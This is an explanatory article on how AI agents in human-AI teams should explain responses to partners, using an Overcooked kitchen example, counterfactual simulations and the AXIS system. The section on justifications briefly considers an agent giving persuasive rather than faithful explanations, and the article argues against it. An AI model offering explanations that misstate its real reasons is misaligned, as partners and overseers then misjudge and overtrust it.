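# Explaining an AI teammate: what an agent should make clear when it responds to its human partners

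## What is a human-AI team, and what does explanation mean in one?

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and one AI agent that work toward a shared goal and whose actions depend on each other. Here, an agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions, such as a drone that searches a collapsed building alongside a rescue worker, or a software character that plays on the same side as a person in a video game. Much of what the agent does is a response to what the person has just done or said, and the person will often want to know why it chose that response.

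A human and an AI agent are cooking together in a shared kitchen. A soup is ready in one pot, and a second pot still needs an onion. The agent is on its way to get a plate for the finished soup, but the human takes the plate first, so the agent goes to fetch an onion instead. The agent changed tasks because of what the human did, so someone watching only the agent would see no reason for the change.

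### What makes it a team

The definition above rests on interdependence, the condition in which one team member's best action depends on what another does. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work with people, distinguishes hard dependencies from soft ones. A dependency is hard when one party cannot do the job without the other, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds faces a heavier load. It is soft when one party could do the job alone but the two do better together. The paper counts small courtesies as soft dependencies, such as a warning to watch one's step. The two cooks have a soft dependency as long as either could make and serve a soup alone. It becomes hard if a counter divides the room, with the onions on one side and the pots on the other.

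Interdependence also comes in degrees, even for the same team. *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022) gives a search-and-rescue example. If the robot does all the exploring and the human does all the rescuing, they hardly need each other. If they explore the building together, each has to know which rooms the other has checked.

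Researchers do not agree on how much interdependence it takes to make a team. Berretta and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, reserve "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, which also involves some social bonding. Many experimental studies would probably not meet that standard. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers by how the teams in them worked. In the largest group, with 18 studies, a single AI assists a single person, typically with a recommendation, and the person makes the final decision. Hughes and Habli find it difficult to say how the AI in that group is more than a tool, since the person could do the whole task without it. They calculate that a strict reading of the usual definition, which requires the AI to have unique capabilities and people to perceive it as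 a teammate, would exclude 25 studies, or 46% of their sample. Defining a team by interdependence alone keeps those studies in, but the term then covers very different arrangements, and it helps to separate three of them.

In the oversight arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the person gives the agent a task, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. In the kitchen, the human would assign the soup to the agent, stand outside, and stop it if it reached for the wrong pot. Johnson and colleagues see a weakness in dividing work this way because who is better suited to a task changes with the time and the situation, and some tasks are joint by nature, so the human and the agent have to coordinate however they divide the work.

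In the support arrangement, the agent advises and the person decides. Hughes and Habli label this large group in their sample "AI Assistant". In one study from the group, the person estimates the price of a house, sees the AI's prediction, and then adjusts it to reach the final figure. An AI cook in this role would suggest fetching an onion and leave the fetching to the human.

The two cooks in the example act in the same space at the same time, and either can do any job. Hughes and Habli call this "Paired Equanimity" and found only four studies of it. In one, a person and an AI each drive a car in the video game *Rocket League* and pass a ball back and forth to score goals.

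Some systems mix these arrangements. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, drones search a maze for treasure themselves and also advise a human player where to go. Still, the differences matter when interpreting evidence. Hughes and Habli point out that "AI Assistant" and "Paired Equanimity" teams have almost no characteristics in common, and doubt that findings about one will apply to the other. For example, results from an experiment on whether people accept an AI's label for a photograph may not apply to a human and an AI cooking together.

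The idea of the machine as a teammate grew out of robotics and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a field shifting from studying how people interact with automation to studying how they team up with systems that have some autonomy. Luebbers and Hayes (2024), in *Explainable Guidance and Justification for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, write that robots traditionally either ran on their own or were controlled remotely by a person, and that the robot teammate is a third option that has drawn much attention over the past twenty years. Some of the theory comes from linguistics. Johnson and colleagues take their notion of joint activity from the linguist Herbert Clark, who contrasted playing a musical solo with playing a duet. The notes may look the same, but in a duet each player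 has to keep track of the other.

### The kitchen as a research game

The shared kitchen closely resembles Overcooked-AI, a game that researchers use to study coordination. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built it as a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked* and described it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Players try to serve as many soups as possible before time runs out. The only objects are onions, dishes and soups. Players put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to the serving area, which earns every player a reward of 20. At each time step, a player can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

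This is fairly easy for a single player, but two players can bump into each other or duplicate work. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives the example of two players who each fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens to bring out different versions of the problem. "Cramped Room" is so small that collisions are hard to avoid. In "Forced Coordination", neither player can serve a dish alone, so the dependency is hard in Johnson and colleagues' sense. In "Counter Circuit", players do better if they think to pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it.

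One of their illustrations closely resembles the scene with the plate. The human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that is not yet full. Given the layout, the pair would do best if the human put an onion in the pot and the agent served the soup, but the human is probably going for a plate. An agent that expects its partner to play perfectly will assume the human is about to turn round, and will keep walking towards a plate of its own. The agent in the running example avoids this mistake by changing its plan when the human takes the plate.

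Researchers still use the game. *NestRL* (2026), a paper on training agents and people to adapt to each other, treats it as a standard benchmark and uses versions with three or six recipes. In the six-recipe version, some partners can prepare only some of the dishes, so the agent also has to work out what its partner can do.

The game is a multi-agent Markov decision process, a standard way to describe several parties making decisions step by step. A *state* records where each cook stands, what each is holding, and what is in the pots at a given moment. At every step each cook picks an *action*, and the state and the cooks' actions together determine how likely each possible next state is. A *reward* function scores how well the team is doing. Both cooks receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. A *policy* is the rule, often learned, by which an agent chooses an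 action in each situation.

This is enough to show why the agent cannot pick its best action without considering its partner. Write Q(x, y) for the total reward the team can expect if the agent now fetches x and the person fetches y. With one soup ready and one pot an onion short:

Q(onion, plate) > Q(plate, plate), but Q(plate, onion) > Q(onion, onion).

If the person is getting the plate, the agent should get the onion, and vice versa.

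A wrong guess about the partner does more harm here than it would in a competitive game. Carroll and colleagues show this with two toy games. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst and expects a score of 3, but its human opponent blunders and it gets 7. In the cooperative one, the agent expects 8 because it assumes its partner will make the best move, but the partner blunders and the team gets 1. Similarly, in the kitchen game, they found that policies trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies but much worse with a computer model of a human player.

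So each side needs some expectation of the other, usually called a *mental model*. The term covers both a person's working picture of how the agent behaves and an agent's stored picture of the person. Carroll and colleagues gave some of their agents a model of the person. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of humans in each kitchen and trained a program to predict a human player's next action from the state of the game. The human's model of the agent is usually less explicit. If the human cook has come to believe that the agent always finishes what it starts, the turn towards the onion will surprise them, and they may ask about it.

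### Explanation, justification and transparency

An *explanation* is information given to a person about why an agent acted, or will act, in a particular way. In the kitchen, the agent might say, "You took the plate, and the second pot was missing an onion."

The study of such explanations belongs largely to a field called explainable AI, which goes back at least to MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections and could print the chain of rules behind its advice. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of experts, says these printouts improved both trust and insight but were unsatisfactory as explanations for people. They tended to give all the reasoning, whether or not anyone wanted it.

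In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on what people want from an explanation. He defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argues that people who ask why P happened are asking why it happened *rather than Q*, even if they don't mention Q. The human cook who asks "Why did you go for the onion?" most likely means "rather than carry on towards the plate", so a good answer has to address the plate. It also has to suit the listener. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, argues that no text is an explanation in itself, because its explanatory value depends on what the listener already knows and is trying to do. "Second pot" may be enough for a cook who has played fifty rounds with the agent, but useless to a newcomer.

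A *justification* is an explanation meant to show that an action was right or reasonable, often given when the action has surprised the partner. For example, "Fetching the onion gets the next soup cooking sooner" justifies the move by its benefit, without mentioning what prompted it. Luebbers and colleagues use the word in roughly this way. When their drones suddenly recommend a new route, the human player may find the change strange and disregard it, so the drones add a justification at that moment to convince the player.

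*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) distinguishes more sharply between justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, and explanations, which are the actual reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it. But the real motive may have been money, because some ministers hold shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks that stands to gain from the tax.

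In the kitchen example, a good reason for an action may also differ from its cause. Suppose the agent had learned only to turn away from any spot where another player is standing. Getting the next soup cooking sooner would still be a good reason to fetch the onion, but it would not have contributed to the agent's decision to turn round. Under the broader definition of justification, as an explanation with a certain purpose, the reason given may or may not be the real one. An explanation is called *faithful* if it names the actual causes of the behaviour.

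Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to do something positive. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* rejects that approach, arguing that explanations should expose how a system works rather than persuade. The second view looks more plausible in a team. A cook who believes that the agent was thinking about the next soup, when in fact it avoids occupied spots, will misjudge it the next time the two come near each other. A persuasive explanation could also lead people to trust the agent more than its reliability warrants.

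*Transparency* is how much a person can see of an agent's goals, plans, reasons and uncertainty, whether or not they ask. In the kitchen game, a coloured marker that always sits on the object the agent is heading for could provide some of it. Verhagen and colleagues use the word more narrowly, calling a robot transparent when it discloses what it is doing and explainable when it adds why. The National Academies committee uses "display transparency" for a picture of the system's actions as they happen, and "explainability" for a look back at the reasoning behind them.

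Under either division, the marker is only a partial explanation. When it jumps from the plate to the onion, the human can see that the agent has changed its plan, but not that the human's own move caused the change.

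## What must a teammate explain that a lone agent need not?

A teammate has to explain two things that a lone agent doesn't: how it read its partner, and what its choice means for the partner's next move. When a robot vacuum cleaner turns away from a chair, its goal and surroundings explain the turn, because it was cleaning the floor and the chair was in its path. The goal and surroundings of the agent in the kitchen only partly explain why it turned towards the onion. It also relied on a guess that the human was on the way to serve the soup. The turn affects what the human should do next, since the agent is no longer going to serve the soup and someone has to.

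The agent's explanation should include its guess about what the human intends, because that guess can be wrong. Suppose the human took the plate to put it on a counter within the agent's reach, and expected the agent to serve the soup. If the agent says "The second pot needs an onion", the human may not notice the misunderstanding, because that is true. "I thought you were going to serve the soup" would reveal it at once.

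A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on the guess. As before, Q(x, y) is the team's expected reward, with the agent's errand first and the person's second. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that the person is going for the plate, and assume that otherwise they are going for an onion. The agent should fetch the onion if

p × Q(onion, plate) + (1 − p) × Q(onion, onion) > p × Q(plate, plate) + (1 − p) × Q(plate, onion).

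Suppose duplicating the person's errand hurts the team equally for either errand. The condition then simplifies to p > 0.5. An agent that puts p at 0.9 will go for the onion, and one that puts it at 0.3 will go for the plate. Both have the same goal in the same kitchen, so any explanation of why they act differently has to mention p.

### Four levels of explanation

In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) sort explanations by how much of an agent's reasoning they cover. They adapted the idea from research on animal behaviour. A vervet monkey may give an alarm call automatically when it sees a snake, or move towards a patch of colour in the trees because it wants fruit. A monkey in a zoo may see a keeper carrying a bucket and conclude that the keeper intends to feed it. Each case requires an explanation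 that attributes more to the monkey's mind than the one before.

For artificial agents, they define four levels, which would give four different explanations of the turn in the kitchen:

| Level | What the explanation cites | What the agent might say |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order (reactive) | What the agent has just perceived | "You took the plate, and the second pot was missing an onion." |
| First-order (disposition) | The agent's own goals, beliefs or memories | "I want the next soup to start cooking soon." |
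| Second-order (social) | What the agent believes about its own or others' mental states | "I thought you were going to serve the finished soup." |
| Nth-order (cultural) | What the agent believes others expect of it | "Whoever takes the plate usually serves, so I assumed you expected me to fill the other pot." |

Dazeley and colleagues think the lower two levels of explanation are enough for machines that people can stay away from, such as vacuum cleaners and robots in an automated packing facility. They want the higher levels for robot carers and self-driving cars, which have to anticipate what people will do. Roughly, then, a teammate has to go beyond the first-order explanations that are enough for a lone agent.

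The first row of the table counts as reactive even though it mentions the partner, because "You took the plate" only reports something the agent perceived, just as "A chair was in the way" would. If the agent explains how it recognised the human's intention, for instance by highlighting the two steps towards the plates that revealed it, Dazeley and colleagues class that as a reactive explanation of the agent's prediction. To give a social explanation, the agent has to say how the prediction affected its own decision. Their 2021 survey of the field found many systems that predicted people's actions, intentions or emotions, but relatively little work on explaining what the systems did with those predictions.

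An agent can't give an honest social explanation unless it represents something like the person's intention. Dazeley and colleagues point out that an agent that models only behaviour can say what it expected a person to do, but not why it expected that. Carroll and colleagues' model of a human player, for example, predicts only the next action. An agent relying on it could truthfully say "I expected you to walk to the pot", but not "I thought you wanted to serve", because it never had that belief.

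A different problem with first-order explanations is that they are often uninformative. In the kitchen game, the human already knows that every agent is trying to serve soup. Dazeley and colleagues accept that explaining a goal is not particularly useful when the agent has only one fixed goal. It becomes useful when the agent moves between sub-tasks, such as serving and filling pots, because the human may not know which one it is working on.

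The cultural level includes national customs. In one of the paper's examples, two people walk straight towards each other in a shopping centre. In Australia, each steps to the left and expects the other to do the same, but a visitor who does this in the United States, where people step to the right, may cause a collision. The level also covers understandings between people who know each other, which are more relevant to a small team. For example, after fifty rounds, two cooks may have settled into a habit that whoever touches the plate serves the soup.

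An agent that knows about such a habit can tell when it is about to break the habit and cause an *expectation mismatch*, a gap between what the partner thinks the agent will do and what it does. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) describes two ways to handle a mismatch. The agent can choose a plan closer to what the person expects, even if that plan is less efficient, or it can keep the most efficient plan and explain it. Always deferring to people is not a good solution. Dazeley and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that always gives way to every other car. It may never get anywhere, and it would confuse other drivers, who don't expect a car to do that.

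### A partner's action as a cause

The levels classify explanations but don't show how a person's action changes what the agent does. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021) propose a causal framework for this in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*. The framework applies to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

They adapted it from Böhm and Pfister's model of how ordinary people explain behaviour. In the adapted version, an outcome results either from the agent's own action or from an event outside its control. The agent acts in pursuit of a goal, and which goal it pursues depends on its disposition, meaning its current internal priorities. What the agent perceives can change its disposition, and so can the expectations that others have of it. When the agent changes its behaviour because of what another agent did or said,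 the framework treats that action or message as an event that can alter the agent's disposition and goals. Dazeley and colleagues extend this to human collaborators. In the kitchen, the chain might run as follows:

1. Event: the human takes the plate.
2. Disposition: serving the finished soup becomes less urgent for the agent, because the human seems to be doing it.
3. Goal: the agent switches from serving to filling the second pot.
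4. Action: it turns round and fetches an onion.
5. Outcome: the second soup starts cooking sooner.

If the human had said "I'll serve this one" without touching the plate, that message would have started the same chain.

People rarely state every step when they explain something. Someone with scratched hands may just say "I tripped", and the listener infers that they feared injury and reached out to break their fall. An agent can shorten its explanations too, but it should be careful about which steps it omits. "You took the plate, so I got an onion" omits step 2, the agent's interpretation of the human's behavior. A human who meant to pass the plate over the counter needs that step most.

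The framework treats a partner's action as an event, in the same category as wheel slippage. This is unsatisfying because the human, unlike a wheel, acted for a purpose in taking the plate and may have been responding to the agent. Dazeley and colleagues partly address this by requiring an agent that explains events to be able to model other actors, which takes it up to the social level. The agent would predict how the situation was going to develop, then compare the response it would have made with the one it made to what actually happened. This gives it a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened had something been different: "If you had left the plate alone, I would have served the soup."

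A bigger concern is that the agent may have nothing inside it that corresponds to steps 2 and 3. Many reinforcement-learning agents have a single fixed goal and go straight from perception to action. Dazeley and colleagues say that such an agent, if it has no model of its environment, is essentially learning a habit rather than a goal. They offer a simplified framework for ordinary agents, with only perception, action and outcome, and report that it captures most of the research they reviewed. As of 2021, they knew of no reinforcement-learning work that explained an agent's response to unexpected events or to others' expectations.

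So if the kitchen agent has an ordinary learned policy, the five-step chain may sound plausible without accurately explaining the agent's behavior. To make the chain accurate, a designer could build an agent that explicitly chooses among sub-tasks. Dazeley and colleagues recommend such methods, which already exist, because they give the agent something meaningful to explain.

### What the partner needs to see

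It is also possible to start from the listener, and ask what information a person needs in order to work with the agent. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, took this approach in a model they developed for the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. In the engineer Mica Endsley's theory, it involves perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. The model has three matching levels of information about an agent:

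- Level 1 is what the agent is doing and intends to do. In the kitchen, this could be a marker on the onion.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. For example, the second pot is one onion short and the way to the onions is clear.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain it is. The agent might predict that the second pot will be full in six time steps, unless the two cooks get in each other's way.

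People don't always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. They also don't expect more transparency always to increase trust, since a display that shows an agent is unreliable should make people trust it less. Several experiments have tested displays built on the model.

All three levels describe the agent, which suits an operator supervising a robot, but none specifically covers what the agent believes about the person. The human in the kitchen could see the marker on the onion, the missing ingredient and the six-step forecast, and still not know that the agent had misread the plate.

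In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) distinguished robot-*to*-human transparency, information about the robot itself, from robot-*of*-human transparency, in which the robot communicates its awareness of the human and their teamwork. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022), a review, identifies Lyons's dimensions and Chen and colleagues' levels as the two main approaches to agent transparency. The two are compatible, since a designer could apply the three levels to either of Lyons's categories.

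In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018) later extended the army model in the same direction because they thought agents were turning from tools into teammates. One of their examples is the Autonomous Squad Member, a small simulated robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers. Its display shows what it perceives the squad to be doing, its own plans, and the main consideration behind them. If the display shows the wrong activity, a soldier can tell that the robot may act on that mistake.

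In the extended model, information flows both ways. The person can question the agent's reasoning, comment on its plan or correct its forecast. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent reveals that it planned around constraints x, y and z. The person knows from an intelligence report that z is unimportant, and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the explanation, the person might never have realised that z was making the plan worse.

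It can be better to correct an agent's reasoning than its plan, as the kitchen example shows. If the human only says "Serve the soup", the agent will turn back, but it will still believe that a person who takes a plate is going to serve, and will probably make the same mistake in the next round. Saying "I was passing you the plate" corrects that belief, provided the agent can learn from the remark.

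This two-way version also requires the agent to understand the human's intent, constraints and overall objective. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) criticises the original model for neglecting the AI's side and credits the extension with including it. In 2018, however, the extension was mostly a proposal. Chen and colleagues reviewed experiments that had tested information going from the agent to the person, and left testing the two-way display to a future study.

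### Observable, predictable and directable

Johnson and colleagues ask what team members must be able to do because they depend on each other, whereas the army model lists information to display. They settle on three requirements, which all apply to the human as well as the machine.

*Observability* means that others can see the relevant parts of a team member's status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the environment. It also means that the team member can notice and interpret others' signals. *Predictability* means that a team member acts regularly enough for others to rely on its actions when they plan their own, and that it takes their actions into account too. *Directability* means that a team member can influence what others do and be influenced by them. Johnson and colleagues count not only orders but also suggestions, warnings and any other information that someone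 gives expecting it to change behaviour.

A field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen illustrates these requirements. Scientists worked with a robot in a desert but could not see it carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to work out what had gone wrong. They also had trouble understanding why it made certain decisions. Some actions could be performed only by the robot, and in those situations the scientists could not impose their authority. Explanations would have helped with the first two problems but not the third.

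Directability covers how an explanation guides the partner's next action, which the levels of explanation leave out. When the agent says "I'm getting the onion", it explains what it is doing, but it also tells the human that serving the soup is now their job. A teammate's explanation during a task nearly always does both, whether or not the designer intended it. Leaving something out can therefore misdirect the partner as well as leave them uninformed. If the agent mentions only the onion and the human was counting on the agent to serve, the soup may sit in the pot while each waits for the other.

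An agent can also meet the three requirements without words. If it always goes for an onion when the human takes a plate, a human who has learned the pattern doesn't need an announcement. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a review, concludes that effective teamwork doesn't always require explicit communication, and warns that too much transparency may disrupt social cues. But it also cites research in which AI systems that volunteered updates and clarified their intentions improved coordination significantly. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for sufficient rather than maximum observability, predictability and directability, and how much is sufficient depends on how interdependent the teammates are. In the kitchen divided by a counter, each cook has to know about every handover, but two cooks who could each make a soup alone need less information.

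### What people tell each other

These accounts all describe what an agent should provide in principle. In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action*, Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2024) studied what people tell and ask each other while doing a job. They ran 20 sessions of a simulated emergency, each with a team of two to four people and no AI agents. The teams had 20 minutes to find dangerous objects and carry them to a goal area.

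The researchers designed the task so that people would have to talk. Many objects were too heavy for one person. Everyone had a sensor that measured weight perfectly but could be wrong about danger, and some sensors were more accurate than others. Players could find out for certain whether a reading was right only by carrying the object to the goal, but they could improve their odds by comparing readings with their teammates. They communicated by text chat, which reached anyone within five metres.

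The teams sent 2,607 messages. Four researchers labelled 1,000 of them, drawn from 15 sessions, and at least three agreed on a label for 61%. Among that 61%, the most common were automatic messages, which players could send with one click to share everything their sensor had recorded about an object, including the probability that its danger reading was correct. The next most common were confirmations such as "Ok 9", followed by messages about what someone was doing, such as "I'll explore in the next room", and then messages about an object's features.

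The researchers also had a label for "why" messages, which either asked for a justification or gave one. No message got that label from three or more researchers.

People on a team do seem to care about reasons. The four researchers noticed that players discussed why they thought an object was dangerous by exchanging sensor readings. One player wrote "Nothing here for me. Only 2 but that one is too heavy". Roig Vilamala and colleagues present this as a message about features, but it also explains why the player is not picking anything up. The players seem to have given the facts and let their teammates work out the reasoning. There may also have been "why" messages among the 39% of messages on which no three researchers agreed on a label.

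Some messages also asked what a teammate intended, such as "Do you want to pick up another one" in the "doing" category. An AI agent can also ask instead of guessing, if its partner has time to answer.

Teams that sent more messages collected fewer objects overall (a correlation of −0.28), but a larger share of what they collected was dangerous (0.30). The number of dangerous objects was almost unrelated to the number of messages (0.05). Roig Vilamala and colleagues infer that the benefits of sharing information can make up for the time spent typing. With only 20 sessions, though, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance. The message counts also include every message a team sent, so the correlations can't show whether explanations in particular helped.

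The results suggest that most of what an AI teammate says could be facts and *status explanations*, short messages about what it is doing now, without its reasons. But a status explanation from a person may tell the reader more than the same words from an agent. When a human teammate writes that they are going to the next room, the reader can imagine being in their place and guess why, whereas a learned policy may have gone there for a reason that no person would guess. The study can't show whether people would ask "why" more often if their teammate were a machine. The planned next step was to run the experiment with robots.

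### A checklist for the agent

The following checklist is a synthesis of the work above, and none of the papers proposes it in this form. When an agent changes its plan because of something its partner did, a full explanation would cover four things:

1. What the agent saw you do: "You took the plate." This is the event at the start of the causal chain. Stating it lets the human catch an error of perception, for instance if they had only been standing next to the plates.
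2. What it took you to intend: "I thought you were going to serve the soup." This is the social level of explanation, and it gives the human a chance to correct a misreading.
3. What it changed as a result: "So I stopped going for a plate and went for an onion." Mentioning the abandoned plan supplies the contrast that Miller finds behind why-questions.
4. What it will do and needs from you next: "I'll fill the second pot, and the finished soup still needs serving." This draws on the forecasts in Chen and colleagues' third level and on Johnson and colleagues' directability.

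An agent would rarely need to say all of this. Both cooks saw the plate go, and a marker that jumps to the onion can convey most of the third item. The second item is the hardest for the human to work out from watching, so it is often the most worth stating. An agent that predicts only its partner's movements has no belief about the human's intention, so it should report only the movement it expected, as in "I expected you to go to the pot".

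## How can an agent tell which of its partner's actions it was responding to?

To find out, a designer can change one of the partner's actions in a simulation and check whether the agent still makes the same choice. This counterfactual test needs a saved copy of the situation, the agent's policy, and a simulator that works out what happens next. In the kitchen, the simulation would start just before the human takes the plate. It would run many times, because the agent and the human may both act partly at random. Here are some invented results:

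| What happens in the simulation | Runs out of 100 in which the agent fetches the onion |
|---|---|
| The human takes the plate, as in the real game | 90 |
| The human does not take the plate | 20 |
| The human takes the plate, but the soup timer is different | 85 |

In 100 runs of each kind, the agent fetches the onion 70 more times when the human takes the plate, so the plate mattered a great deal. Changing the timer changes the count by only 5, which could easily be chance with this many runs. The agent can say "I went for the onion because you took the plate" and leave out the timer.

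The second row is vague, because a human who doesn't take the plate might stand still, fetch an onion or leave the kitchen, and the agent could respond differently to each. Miller's point about contrasts helps in choosing among these alternatives. If the human wonders why the agent didn't serve the soup, a useful alternative is one in which the agent would have served it, such as the human going for an onion.

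These runs show what the agent usually does in such a situation. To explain one particular round, the simulation should keep that round's random events the same and change only the action. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) work out which random events could have produced the recorded game, then replay it with those events fixed. However, two models can fit all the recorded behaviour and still give different answers about what would have happened in a single case. Triantafyllou and colleagues add a mathematical assumption that leaves only one answer, but acknowledge that real systems often violate assumptions of this kind.

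### Was it the missing plate or the human's intention?

When the human takes the plate, the agent can no longer pick it up, and it also has new evidence that the human is going to serve the soup. Either change could lead the agent to go for the onions, but "There was no plate left" and "I thought you were going to serve" are different explanations.

A designer can separate them with two artificial situations. In one, the simulator deletes the plate while the human is standing somewhere else. In the other, the human takes a plate but an identical one stays within the agent's reach. Again with invented numbers, the agent might fetch the onion this often in 100 runs:

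| | The human takes no plate | The human takes a plate |
|---|---|---|
| **A plate is still available** | 20 | 80 |
| **No plate is available** | 30 | 90 |

Losing the plate adds 10 runs in either column, while seeing the human take one adds 60 in either row. This suggests the agent was mostly responding to what it thought the human intended, but an agent that only avoids occupied spots would also turn away. To rule that out, the designer could have the human stand by the plates without taking one.

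Real results will rarely add up this neatly. Suppose the agent fetched the onion only 50 times when the human took a plate and another was available. Seeing the human take a plate would then add 30 runs by itself, and losing the plate would add 10. The two together would still add 70, so the other 30 would come from the combination.

Triantafyllou and colleagues deal with the same problem when they split the effect of an action on a final outcome. They measure the part that passes through the agents' later actions, then subtract the effect of putting the rest of the world back as it was. Applied to the kitchen, the calculation would be

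90 − 20 = (50 − 20) − (50 − 90),

which credits 30 runs to the human's apparent intention and 40 to the missing plate. Starting with the plate instead would credit it with 10 and the intention with 60. So a statement such as "It was mostly because of the plate" can depend on the order of the calculation.

In one of their examples, an AI recommends treatments for sepsis in a simulated hospital, and a clinician can overrule it. For a case where treatment failed, they estimate an 82% chance that it would have succeeded if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10. About 46% of that effect would have come through the clinician's and the AI's later actions, and 54% through the patient's condition.

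This method explains outcomes, so it can miss a response that did not affect them. In another experiment, the researchers made a simulated robot pick up the wrong object. A language model directing the robots changed its instructions in response, but got no credit for the effect on the team's reward because it could not act on the environment directly. The framework also has no variable for what one agent believes about another, because its agents choose actions based only on the current state.

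A designer can sometimes look for such beliefs inside the agent. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) uses simple decoders, called linear probes, to test whether the memory of Overcooked-AI agents contains information about a partner's speed or competence. But an agent may store information without using it for a particular choice. To show that a belief caused the turn towards the onion, the designer would have to alter the belief and see whether the agent still turned.

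*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a summary of doctoral research in progress, suggests a way to make a similar distinction from behaviour. It measures an agent's intention to do something as the probability that the agent will end up doing it. That probability can fall because the agent has other priorities or because the goal has become harder to reach. To tell these apart, Montese compares it with the highest probability the agent could achieve if it pursued only that goal. In the kitchen, losing the only plate would lower both probabilities for serving the soup. Believing that the human will serve the soup would lower only the probability that the agent will end up serving it.

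### Several causes at once

Testing one action at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose the human takes the plate and says "I'll serve this one". Suppose also that, in 100 simulations of each case, the agent fetches the onion 90 times when the human does both, 88 times when the human does only one, and 20 times when the human does neither. Removing either action lowers the count by only 2, so each seems irrelevant, but removing both lowers it by 70.

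A standard solution is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each cause adds over every possible order of the causes. Taking the plate adds 68 runs if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the remark, for an average of 35. The remark also gets 35, for a total of 70. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this method to divide an effect among agents. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately in the hospital simulation, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, whereas the Shapley values always added up to the joint effect.

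This method can require many simulations. Ten possible causes can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, so running each combination 100 times would take 102,400 simulations. In practice, someone has to decide which causes are worth testing.

### Letting a language model choose what to test

AXIS, a system described in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to decide which actions an agent was responding to. The language model queries a simulator about the behaviour of a separate driving program, so it isn't reporting its own reasons. Gyevnár and colleagues published a revised account in 2026.

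The system follows a theory that people choose explanations by imagining similar situations and looking for a cause that correlates with the event across them. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drinking rather than the tree, because in the similar situations they imagine, the driver crashes when drunk and not when sober, whether or not that tree is there.

In one test scenario, a car called vehicle 0 is driving in the right-hand lane. Vehicle 1 cuts in front of it and slows down sharply to turn right, and vehicle 0 moves into the left lane. Someone asks why. AXIS then works as follows:

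1. It turns what vehicle 0 observed into text, including the positions and speeds of the vehicles and named manoeuvres such as "change left".
2. The language model picks one of four commands. "Add" puts a new vehicle on the road, "remove" takes one away, "what if" makes a vehicle perform a different manoeuvre, and "what" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time.
3. The simulator carries out the command and reports the new behaviour and how well it served vehicle 0's goals, such as arriving quickly.
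4. The language model writes a provisional explanation.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model has enough information or has used ten rounds. It then writes a final explanation from everything it has learned.

In this scenario, vehicle 0 stays in its lane when vehicle 1 is removed, which shows that vehicle 1 influenced vehicle 0's decision to change lanes. If the model forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane with vehicle 1 present, the drive becomes slower and less safe, which shows why changing lanes was worthwhile. Looking up a third vehicle shows that it was giving way and had no influence on the decision.

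In the kitchen, the equivalent of "remove" would delete the human. This would show whether the human affected the agent's choice, but not which of the human's actions did. To tell whether the agent was responding to the human going for the plate, the model would need a "what if" command that sends the human to the onions instead.

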